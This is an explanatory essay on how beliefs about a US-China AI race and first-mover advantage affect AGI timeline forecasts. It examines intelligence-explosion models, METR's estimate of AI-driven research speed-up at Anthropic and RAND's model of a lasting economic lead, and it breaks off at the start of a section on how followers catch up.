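# How beliefs about great-power rivalry and first-mover advantage shape AI forecasts

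## What do a race, a lead and a timeline mean in AI forecasting?

AI forecasting means estimating when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability and what will follow. Many forecasters assume that the United States and China are racing to build AI that can do most human intellectual work, and that whichever country finishes first will gain lasting power over the other. A government that believes this may spend more, regulate less and accept more danger than it otherwise would, and any of those choices could change how soon the technology arrives.

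In December 2026, the best AI systems often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. The strongest public models are American, and the best downloadable Chinese models are some months behind.

### The basic terms

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. A single AGI system could, for example, do the work of both a tax lawyer and a structural engineer. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, let each contributor choose a definition, and most settled on human-level performance across a wide range of tasks, with some autonomy. Other definitions are financial. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists one that sets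 the threshold at $100 billion in profits. A company could presumably earn that much from a product that still failed at half the jobs in an office.

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive tasks, such as a system that could plan better than any general and invent more than any laboratory. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that it might surpass humans about as much as we surpass frogs or fieldmice. One route from AGI to superintelligence is an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI improves AI research, which produces better AI at an increasing pace. If each generation of AI halved the time needed to build the next, and the first took a year, all later generations would arrive within the following year. Real research would hit limits long before then, and where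 those limits lie is one of the main disputes in the field.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. The scenario *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo and colleagues, compares OpenAI's GPT-4, which took about 2×10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, with a model that its fictional leading company trains using 10²⁷, fifty times as many. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* explains that a shortage of compute makes it harder for developers to train large models, run experiments and serve customers. They can partly make up for the shortage by using the compute they have more efficiently.

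A timeline is a forecast of when a stated milestone will arrive, usually a spread of probability over many years. The median is the year by which the forecaster gives even odds. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a panel of experts gave AGI a median date of 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039 and a three-in-four chance by 2065. Those figures cover only the futures in which AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Half of 80% is 40%, so with that assumption removed the panel's chance of AGI by 2050 is nearer 40% than 50%. (The sum is rough, because medians across a panel do not multiply exactly.)

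The milestone matters as much as the year. The institute set a high bar, a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost of human labour. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the 2026 median for the first "general AI" was November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. The median for the first "weakly general" AI was about three years earlier, in September 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses another milestone, the "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. The twenty years between the Metaculus date and the expert panel's partly reflect disagreement about AI and partly about what to call AGI, but the two medians alone do not show how much each contributes.

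A lead is the time by which one developer or country reaches a given capability before another. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured one by counting the days since an American model first matched the score of the best downloadable model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro. The gap grew from 64 days at Kimi's release in November to 93 days by 3 December, because a lead counted this way grows by a day for every day the follower releases nothing. The measure also covers only public models, and laboratories may have better ones in private.

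First-mover advantage is whatever the leader gains from being early, whether or not the gain lasts. The most extreme form is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. How much, if anything, a leader gains from a 93-day lead depends on what it could do in that time.

### Who is racing whom

A race is narrower than a competition. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing to AGI as acting mainly from the goal of getting there faster than others. They add that a race needs a finish line, so there is no such thing as a GDP race. By this definition, a country that wants better AI for its factories is competing without racing to AGI. A perceived race is a belief that a rival is hurrying towards the same goal, whether or not the rival is. Kreps and colleagues' contributors did not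 share a definition of "race", and the editors mention an article that counts five separate races between the United States and China alone.

The competitors in an AI race may be countries or companies, and the two are easy to confuse. The leading company in *AI 2027* has to win "twin arms races", against China and against its American competitors. A company that falls behind loses customers and investors, while a state fears for its security and can do things no company can, such as rewrite regulations, block chip exports or take over a project. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that American companies are the ones racing to AGI, while Chinese strategy puts long-term development first. The two countries' industries are also structured differently. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three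 American companies at the frontier against a changing group of dozens in China.

If every Chinese laboratory closed tomorrow, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still hurry because they would still be competing with each other. A forecaster who attributes all of their speed to competition with China will overestimate how much better relations between the US and Chinese governments would slow AI down.

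Forecasts of who will develop AGI first can change independently of forecasts of when it will arrive. If OpenAI overtook Google and nothing else changed, the odds on who would be first would change but the expected date would not. A chip shortage that delayed every developer by two years would push back the date but might not affect those odds. Metaculus forecasters give an 87% chance that the group behind the first AGI will belong to a for-profit corporation, and 11% that it will be part of a government project. In Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025), forecasters gave Alphabet, Google's parent, about a 35% chance, OpenAI 21% and Anthropic 18%. Between about 60 and 130 people forecast on these questions, compared with some 1,900 on the date of AGI.

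Metaculus forecasters also put the median date for a national AGI project like the Manhattan or Apollo programmes at February 2028, well before their median for AGI itself. Together, the forecasts suggest that states will probably join the race but companies will probably still win it. However, different people answered each question, and nobody reconciled their answers.

### Four claims in one

Talk of an AI race tends to bundle four claims:

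1. A rival is racing to AGI.
2. The first to arrive wins lasting power.
3. Racing brings the arrival forward, meaning the first AGI anywhere.
4. Racing is wise.

A race, a lasting lead and faster progress do not imply one another. In a hypothetical case, Beijing starts a crash programme for AGI and moves its best researchers out of open publication and into sealed laboratories. There they repeat each other's mistakes, and the first AGI comes no sooner than it would have otherwise. Other countries match it within weeks. Beijing raced, but the money was wasted because the programme brought neither faster progress nor a lasting lead.

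Being first to AGI could bring lasting power even if nobody is racing. For example, one company might reach AGI through ordinary product work, trigger an intelligence explosion, and leave its home country permanently ahead. If the pace had depended throughout on chip factories, which take years to build however much anyone spends, a government that tried to hurry would have reduced safety testing without reaching AGI any sooner.

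Belief in a race can also shorten timelines when the rival isn't racing and the lead doesn't last. Suppose the US government mistakes a Chinese industrial programme for a race to AGI and spends heavily to win, so AGI arrives in 2031 instead of 2034. If China then copies the system within months, the United States gains only a brief lead, and the world has three fewer years to prepare. Rendall and colleagues fear something close to this. They judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they urge the United States to avoid provoking it.

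A case in which racing is wise and the rest is false is harder to construct. Suppose a country is far behind a leader that is in no hurry. The country tries to be first and fails, and its attempt doesn't change when the world's first AGI arrives. The leader never gains a hold over it before it has its own AGI. But the country gets that AGI two years earlier than it would have without racing, and the medicines and economic growth that come with it make the attempt worthwhile.

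Some writers also accept only part of this bundle of claims. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, accepts most of it. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), he holds that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage and that China can become competitive once it takes AGI seriously. But he prefers a comfortable lead to a close finish, because a tight race would force both sides to throw caution aside. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, denies that building AGI first automatically brings power. Its *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that a state would still have to turn AGI into wealth and influence, and might sometimes fail. Yet CNAS also advises Washington to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China builds it first.

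Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum go furthest in separating the claims. For much of their argument, they grant that a rival is racing and that the winner could dominate the loser, but they still find the dangers of racing much worse than its supporters admit. They take no position on what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless. They think no country ever has that certainty, and much of their case against racing depends on that being true.

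### From belief to date, and back

Between a belief about a rival and a published date for AGI lies a chain of steps:

belief about the rival → decision to hurry → change in money, rules and care → change in pace → change in the forecast → belief about the rival

Some sources of the belief have an interest in the outcome. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a message to President Trump from Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, headed "America Must Win the AI War". Officials thus get some of their beliefs about China from companies that want friendlier policy. The belief may still be true, but the companies' interest is a reason to look for other evidence.

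A belief that countries are racing to build AI may or may not lead to a decision to hurry. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, but its recommendations are not binding.

A government or company that decides to hurry can change how much it spends, what rules apply and how much care it takes. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* puts the AI spending that four American technology giants announced for 2026 at $650 billion, but these companies also have customers to serve, so it is hard to say how much of the total is due to rivalry with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the view that states should keep regulation to a minimum because outrunning the adversary matters most. A loss of care is harder to see than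 a change in spending or rules. A developer in a hurry may test a model for two weeks where it would once have taken two months, and outsiders may never hear of it.

Rivalry can raise spending, loosen rules and reduce testing without speeding up AI, though people often take the speedup for granted. More money speeds AI up only if there are chips and electricity to buy. Lighter rules help only where rules were the obstacle, and a developer that skimps on testing may cause an accident that halts development. Even when the pace changes, the forecast changes only if the forecaster notices and has not already counted the effect. Someone who extends a trend from the past few years has already included whatever rivalry added to progress in those years.

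Forecasts also influence beliefs about rivalry. An official who reads that AGI is close may conclude that China must be close too, and push for faster development. If a forecaster then moves the predicted date from 2033 to 2030 because US officials are hurrying, and those officials cite 2030 as a reason to hurry, the forecast and the policy reinforce each other even though nobody has learned anything new about China.

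The mistaken belief that the United States and China are racing to build AGI can also start such a race. If Chinese leaders see the United States rushing to build it, they may decide that they have to compete. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this a self-fulfilling prophecy. They argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way yet, and that a country that holds back makes its rival substantially less likely to start one.

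## Why is the first to build advanced AI expected to gain decisive power?

Governments would have little reason to hurry towards AGI if arriving second cost them only a few months. The belief that it would cost them far more rests on five premises:

1. AI speeds up AI research.
2. The leader reaches that point before its rivals.
3. A small lead in time then becomes a large lead in capability.
4. Capability converts into economic or military power.
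5. The leader uses that power before its rivals catch up.

Each premise depends on the ones before it, so modest doubts compound. If a reader gave each step an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones held, the whole argument would have about a 33% chance. Advocates of racing seldom examine each step separately. Mateusz, in work at the research group Convergence Analysis, complains that they argue about whether the United States should race but take for granted that the prize exists and that the country could win it soon enough to make racing worthwhile.

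### From Good to Kokotajlo

The British mathematician I. J. Good supplied the first premise in 1965. In a passage quoted in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The passage is about machines overtaking people and doesn't mention rival builders.

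Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) added a rival to the argument. His term, decisive strategic advantage, describes what a leader would be able to do, so a country that could dominate the world but chose not to would still have the advantage. How easily a leader could gain it depends on how fast machine intelligence grows. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) gives growth figures from Bostrom's model, in which machine intelligence takes 7.5 months to double but reaches a thousand times its starting level by 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18 months. With growth like that, almost any lead is enough, because a rival about ten months behind on the same curve would only just have doubled its starting level when the leader reached a thousand times that level.

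The case for the first builder gaining decisive power looks weaker if growth is slower. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord argued that a slow takeoff would probably leave many powerful actors, because competitors would have time to develop comparable systems and commercial developers would probably license copies of their own.

Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, argued in 2019 that a single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI progress were gradual, and he put the chance of this at 30% or more. He compared gradual progress to the Industrial Revolution run 10 to 100 times faster. Several times in the past 300 years, he argued, the strongest state could have defeated the entire world of 30 years earlier. At 10 to 100 times the speed, the equivalent lead would be between about four months and three years. He thought a single project might hold a lead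 of that size because he expected research to speed up much more than leaks and spying. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb.

Kokotajlo later found a mistake in this argument and withdrew it. He had measured the lead in secret ideas at one point and in months at another. When everyone's research runs ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many secrets to stay a year ahead. If nine-tenths of the leader's new ideas come from public research, its rivals speed up almost as much as it does, and its lead in months shrinks even while its stock of secrets grows. He still thought a decisive advantage was possible, for instance if one company did 30% of all the research that mattered. But the correction showed that the argument depends on the leader keeping most of the speed-up to itself.

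### What a four-month lead turns into

A made-up example shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose the leader is 4 months ahead, and that research runs 4 times faster for any developer whose AI has crossed some threshold of usefulness. The leader crosses first. By the time the rival crosses, the leader has had 4 months at 4 times the normal speed, and so is 16 months of ordinary progress ahead. If research runs 10 times faster, it is 40 months ahead. The rule is a simple product:

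lead in capability = lead in time × speed-up

From then on the rival also progresses at the faster speed. If the two speeds are equal, the capability gap stays at 16 months of ordinary progress, four times what it was originally, but the rival still reaches every milestone 4 months after the leader.

The table gives the gap, in months of ordinary progress, 4 months after the leader crosses the threshold. All the figures are illustrative.

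| Speed-up | Rival works alone | Rival obtains a month-old copy | Both speed up together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 5.2 | 1.3 | 4 |
| 2 times | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 times | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 10 times | 40 | 10 | 4 |

If the speed-up is slight, very little happens: a gap of 5.2 months is hardly different from the 4 months the two started with.

Copying weakens the argument more. A rival that steals the leader's system is behind only by whatever the leader has done since the theft. If the leader is moving at 4 times the normal speed, a month-old copy leaves the rival behind by 4 months of normal progress instead of 16. Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Aschenbrenner, who believes in the advantage more firmly than most, thought in 2024 that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could steal a finished system, start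 its own intelligence explosion and, by taking fewer precautions, get through it first. A thief would still need enough compute to use the stolen system.

The last column gives the numbers with Kokotajlo's correction applied. If the leader sells access to its research-capable AI or publishes the methods behind it, the rival speeds up at the same time. The gap then stays at 4 months of ordinary progress, which the rival can cover in one month at 4 times the normal speed.

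The example is simplified in at least two ways. Real developers speed up gradually, so a rival a few months behind would already be getting some help from its own AI, and the second column is probably too high for any given speed-up. But the leader's speed might keep rising after the threshold, which would make the column too low.

### How much does AI speed up AI research today?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

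METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models is uncertain. The central figure is 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, measured on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and it tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

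Taken at face value, that puts Anthropic near the table's second row. The best downloadable Chinese model was 93 days behind in early December. Three months at twice the normal speed comes to about six months of ordinary progress, and that assumes the Chinese developer gets no help from AI. A six-month lead might matter a great deal to customers, but it is far short of what world domination would require.

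However, a doubling of overall progress may reflect a much larger change in what researchers can do. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in its assessment, works backwards from METR's figure in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Better models come partly from more training compute and partly from better algorithms. If compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so labour must speed up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to roughly ten times to account for the easy ideas that faster research has already used up. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

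The square-root rule also limits the leader, because improving algorithms ten times faster would take a hundred times as much labour if compute for experiments stayed fixed. A country with brilliant AI researchers, human or artificial, but too few chips might never get near the table's bottom row.

AI models improve fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and much of research isn't like that. In Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR tested models on some of the research tasks that a computer can't check. As Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

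This kind of weakness could limit the speed-up. Suppose a fifth of the work in AI research needs human judgement, and AI does the rest instantly. Research would still take a fifth as long as before, so it would be only five times faster. For a tenfold speed-up, the share that needs human judgement would have to fall to a tenth or less.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the coming year. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. Anthropic evidently believes that rivals could use what METR saw, so at least part of its speed-up might be easy to copy.

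This evidence supports a weak form of the first premise. AI already speeds up AI research at one leading company, by enough to make a short lead somewhat longer. The larger claims about first-mover power hold only if the speed-up grows.

### Can the speed-up keep growing?

Ord starts from a standard equation for self-improving AI. Let A be the AI's capability, and suppose that

rate of improvement = k × Aʳ

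where k is a constant. If r is exactly 1, capability grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If r is above 1, the doublings come faster and faster and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. Nobody expects a literal infinity, but a model like this might describe real progress well for a while before some limit intervenes.

What decides r is a contest between two forces. In the version Ord takes from economics, r = 1 + λ − β. The first symbol, λ, measures how much extra researchers help, allowing for the way they duplicate each other's work. The second, β, measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, then r is 1.2 and progress explodes. Swap the two numbers and r is 0.8, which gives growth slower than exponential. (The numbers are only examples.)

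Thorstad's objection amounts to a claim that β is large. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell eighteen-fold, and the industry kept up its pace of doubling the number of transistors on a chip only by adding more people and money. Productivity fell even more in drug research, where companies won approval for more than forty new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s.

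I don't-know answers are tempting here, but the chip example supports both sides.

For over forty years, more research labour made up for ideas getting harder to find, and AI that can do research is a new supply of labour. Thorstad's evidence shows that ideas get harder to find in most fields, but not that the difficulty grows faster than the number of AI researchers. METR's figures suggest that it didn't grow faster at one company over one year.

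Ord raises a different doubt, about how long each round of AI improvement takes, which he calls the generation time. Capability can become infinite by a definite date only if the rounds keep shrinking towards zero length, as they would if each took half as long as the last. If every round takes at least some minimum time, such as a month, capability stays finite, however large the improvement in each round. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely. Redesigning the software around a model can take seconds, but improving a model's main training takes months and replacing today's chip-making machines could take decades. He expects growth to speed up, settle into a faster exponential and eventually level off.

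Much of this dispute matters less to the first-mover argument than it first appears, because a leader does not need infinite growth, or anything close to it. Thorstad disputes the claim that AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he has a good precedent for distrusting such projections, since a famous model from 1960 had the world's population reaching infinity in 2026. But Ord points out that a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the growth curve, would fit a decade of progress into each year. He also warns that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making it likelier that the winner takes everything.

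It is not yet known whether research will reach ten times its old speed. In Cotra's simplest extrapolation, the acceleration compounds into superintelligence within a year. Ord's mathematics is a reason for caution about any such extrapolation, because small differences in r lead to completely different futures and nobody can measure AI capability precisely enough to detect those differences.

### From capability to power

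Aschenbrenner's case for a decisive military advantage rests largely on the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could give as lopsided an advantage as the coalition had in 1991. He thinks a lead of months might be enough if the intelligence explosion is fast, and he extends the claim even to rivals with nuclear weapons.

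The comparison leaves out the work of turning better AI into military power. The coalition's advantage came from weapons that factories had already built and soldiers had trained with. A developer 40 months ahead in AI research would still have to design the weapons, manufacture them and train an army to use them. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who make this point about procurement and production. Hacking is the most likely exception, because a cyberweapon doesn't need a factory.

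Mateusz doubts that even overwhelming superiority is enough for a country to impose its will, and cites the American failures in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. Iraq is cited on both sides of the argument. The 1991 coalition won in about six weeks but left Saddam Hussein in power. The 2003 invasion removed him within weeks, but the United States then failed for years to control the country. A large technological lead can win battles, but Bostrom's definition requires complete world domination.

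Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argued in 2025 that one country could gain decisive power without fighting, by outgrowing the rest of the world. A one-year lead is worth a constant percentage when two economies grow at the same steady rate, but a rising percentage when growth keeps accelerating. In a toy model, each economy's output is 1 divided by the number of years it has left before some limiting date. A leader with 10 years left is 1.1 times as large as a follower with 11. Nine years later, they have one and two years left, and the leader is twice as large. Six months after that, it is three times as large, although the follower is still one year behind. The effect lasts only while growth keeps accelerating, so it depends on the same limits that Ord describes. RAND has modelled whether a follower could restore the balance through its own policies.

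Whichever kind of power the leader gains, it has to act before the rival catches up. In the worked example it has only four months, but Aschenbrenner suggests that a leader might need to pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make sure its systems are under control. The leader would then come out of the pause two months behind, which at 4 times the normal speed equals 8 months of ordinary progress. This is why he wants a lead of years. It also means that a narrow lead is less useful to a country the more time it spends on safety.

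### What would prove the argument wrong?

The most important premise is that a small lead in time becomes a large lead in capability. METR has found some support for the first premise, that AI speeds up AI research, and the second is easy to accept because somebody will be first whatever happens. The premises about power are much more plausible if the leader is 40 months ahead than if it is 5 months ahead. The argument therefore depends almost entirely on whether the speed-up becomes large and whether the leader can keep it private.

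Both conditions can be tested. If AI came to do most of the research at the leading companies but their overall pace of progress levelled off at about twice the old rate, the speed-up would be too small to make a lead of a few months decisive. The argument would also fail if the pace rose to four or ten times the old rate but the nearest foreign rival stayed about as far behind as it had been at the start, measured in months of progress at the old rate. That would mean the rival was copying the leader's work or getting the same speed-up from its own AI.

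Public benchmarks could miss either result, because companies keep their strongest models to themselves. A fair test would need the kind of inside access METR had at Anthropic, repeated over several years and extended to Chinese developers.

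## When would an economic or technical lead last?

Countries that fall behind in a technology usually catch up, because they can copy what works and invest in it themselves. If AI follows that pattern, any lead will eventually end, and the only uncertainty is how long it will last. Alternatively, a lead could keep growing, with each year's advantage helping to produce a larger one the next year. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, uses an economic model to find out when each outcome would occur.

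Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself until the follower's own policies cannot restore the balance in time to matter. This is a weaker idea than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, because a country could be far richer than its rival and still be unable to give it orders. Sytsma also allows that a large outside shock could end such a lead.

### Two economies and four gaps

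The model has a leader and a follower, each of which could be a country or a bloc of allies. Both produce goods with capital, human workers and AI that can do any job a person can. Sytsma tracks four gaps between them: quality (how productive each side's technology is), deployment (how far AI has spread through the economy), hardware (the chips, data centres and power that run the AI) and capital (everything else firms invest in).

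Every gap is a logarithm, so a gap of 0 means that the two sides are level and a gap of 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. For 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, the leader pulls ahead for reasons outside the model, such as better laboratories. Once that head start has faded, the gaps change each year according to three equations. (The letters here replace Sytsma's Greek ones.)

change in quality gap = S × quality gap + L × deployment gap

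change in deployment gap = U × quality gap − D × deployment gap − chip penalty

change in hardware gap = R × income gap − H × hardware gap

S measures how the size of the quality gap affects its growth. If the follower imitates faster than the leader pulls away, S is negative and the gap shrinks. If S were −0.14, the gap would halve in about five years. If better AI speeds up AI research enough, S is positive, which is how Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion.

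L stands for learning, meaning that widely used AI produces data and experience that help improve it. U stands for uptake, meaning that firms use good AI more widely than bad AI. R is how strongly extra income turns into extra hardware. D and H are the rates at which leads in deployment and hardware fade. The chip penalty applies only when deployment runs ahead of the hardware.

The income gap then follows from the others:

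income gap = 0.3 × capital gap + 0.7 × (quality gap + deployment gap)

If better and more widely used AI doubles what each unit of the leader's labour produces, the leader's income per person is about 1.6 times the follower's while their capital is still equal. It rises to twice the follower's once investment has adjusted. Sytsma ran the model with fast adjustment, which happens at once, and with slow adjustment, which takes years. The gap still widens with slow adjustment, but it takes longer.

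### A lead that widens without an intelligence explosion

A lead can grow in this model even when S is negative and rivals are steadily copying the leader's technology. As long as chips are plentiful, the condition is

L × U > (size of S) × D

The lead grows if the product of L and U, which measure how strongly quality and deployment feed each other, exceeds the product of the rates at which the quality and deployment gaps fade. Suppose both gaps are 0.10 and both fade by 20% a year, so that each loses 0.02. If L and U are both 0.1, the feedback adds only 0.01 to each gap and the lead dies away. If they are both 0.3, it adds 0.03 and the lead grows. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel.

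When chips are scarce, the leader can learn only from the AI it has the hardware to run. The lead then widens if

L × R > (size of S) × (H − R)

If fade rates are again 0.2 and R is 0.05, learning has to be stronger than 0.6 for a lead to last. A chip shortage slows both sides at first, but it can eventually protect the leader because the follower doesn't have enough money to overcome the shortage.

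### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of most of these numbers, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing the values at random from wide ranges. The table gives the results for fast capital adjustment, with slow adjustment in the last column.

| Head start | Gap closes | Gap widens, but to less than 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold, slow capital |
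|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

In this model, a longer head start makes extreme outcomes more common but hardly changes the share of runs in which the gap closes, which stays near 20%. Whether a lead lasts depends on the feedbacks, which are the same however long the head start was. A head start here is a period during which the leader gains ground, which is different from a lead measured in months on a benchmark. After 24 months at the highest setting, the leader's technology is about seven times as good as the follower's.

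To open a 100-fold gap in income per person in 20 years, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, one year's spending would equal everything the follower produces in ten years.

The gaps in the middle column are much smaller. After 20 years the leader's income is on average only 1.3 times the follower's, but Sytsma counts these runs as decisive economic advantages because the gap is still growing. Few runs end up between these extremes because the gap is logarithmic, so each doubling squares the ratio of the two incomes. A ratio of 1.3 becomes 1.7, then 2.9, 8 and 67, and the next doubling takes it past 4,000.

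Of the 2,024 runs that reached 100-fold, 1,942 (96%) had a positive S and so contained an intelligence explosion. These runs took about ten years on average. Another 80 reached 100-fold through the slower loop in which income buys chips. Only two did so through the flywheel alone, because growing deployment usually ran into a shortage of hardware.

### Why these shares are not probabilities

The table's shares of runs in which a leader ends up 100 times richer, 46% to 62%, depend on the ranges that Sytsma chose, so they shouldn't be read as the chance of that outcome. The range for S matters most. Sytsma drew S uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50. Five-eighths of that range is above zero, so about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs assumed an intelligence explosion from the start.

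In this model any positive S makes the gap widen in the end. All the runs in which it closed must therefore come from the other 1,500 or so, and more than half of those did close. Only 82 of them reached 100-fold. With these counts, a reader can replace Sytsma's implied odds of an explosion with others and leave everything else alone:

| Chance of an intelligence explosion | Gap closes | Gap reaches 100-fold |
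|---|---|---|
| 62.5% (Sytsma's range) | 21% | 51% |
| 25% | 42% | 24% |
| 10% | 51% | 13% |
| 0% | 56% | 5% |

These figures are approximate averages across all the head starts and both speeds of capital adjustment. Someone who thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely can accept all the model's equations and still conclude that a 100-fold gap is improbable.

The upper limit of 0.50 is also shaky. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, a growth rate of about 1.4 a year. In the calculation, automated research makes the leader's software improve four times as fast, which adds three times the original rate. Sytsma assumes that half of this increase matters for the wider economy, and that the leader keeps a quarter of that after leaks and imitation. Multiplying 3 × 1.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 gives 0.53, which Sytsma rounds down. The quarter is a guess,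 and how much of a speed-up the leader can keep to itself is the point in dispute. If the leader kept a twentieth, the limit would be about 0.1. If it kept a quarter but the speed-up were twofold, as METR estimated at Anthropic, the limit would be about 0.17.

There is also a mismatch in how the model uses this number. If the leader's software improves at a steady rate that is faster than the follower's, the logarithmic gap between them grows by the same amount every year. In the model, a positive S makes the yearly increase larger as the gap grows. The two increases match only when the leader is about 2.7 times as good as the follower. The model exaggerates the leader's gains when the gap is larger than that, and a 100-fold gap is far larger.

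Even without an explosion, most runs meet the condition for a widening lead until chips run short. Sytsma had no evidence for L or U, so both range from 0 to 1, and their product averages 0.25. The product of the fade rates on the other side of the condition is at most 0.11.

The model also leaves out the fact that a country further behind has more to copy, so catching up may get easier as the gap grows. Sytsma acknowledges that including this effect would turn many endlessly growing gaps into large but limited ones. The model assumes that AI does what its owners want, so it has no runs in which the leader hurries and loses control of its systems.

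Sytsma acknowledges most of this and presents the results as possible outcomes, not as a forecast. Used that way, the model is useful for identifying what someone would have to believe to expect a permanent lead. It also shows that a fairly slow feedback loop between income and chips could produce one.

### Can the follower stop it?

Sytsma next let the follower respond once the leader's income reached five times its own. In a strategy called full-stack denial, the follower tries to slow the leader's research, learning from deployment and hardware purchases all at once. The strong version prevented a 100-fold gap in 92.8% of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 11.5% of cases with one. Where it failed, it delayed that gap by about seven years without an explosion and by little more than one year with one.

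A milder strategy, ecosystem containment, discourages other countries from adopting the leader's AI. Even the strong version worked in only 19.3% of the cases without an explosion and 0.8% of the cases with one. Acting early helped, as strong denial prevented the extreme outcome in about a quarter of explosion cases if the follower began it well before the gap reached fivefold.

The contrast between 92.8% and 11.5% is weaker evidence about policy than it seems. Strong denial lowers S by 0.06, and S can be as high as 0.50. A run that starts with S at 0.30 continues at 0.24, which is still an explosion. If denial could lower S by 0.3, most of those runs would reverse, and nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. The 92.8% comes from only about 80 runs. A real follower would also need some control over the leader's supplies before it could deny the leader anything.

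### How followers catch up

Sytsma represents imitation and leaks with a few rates at which a lead fades. In AI, these rates cover several separate ways of catching up, some of which are much easier to block than others.

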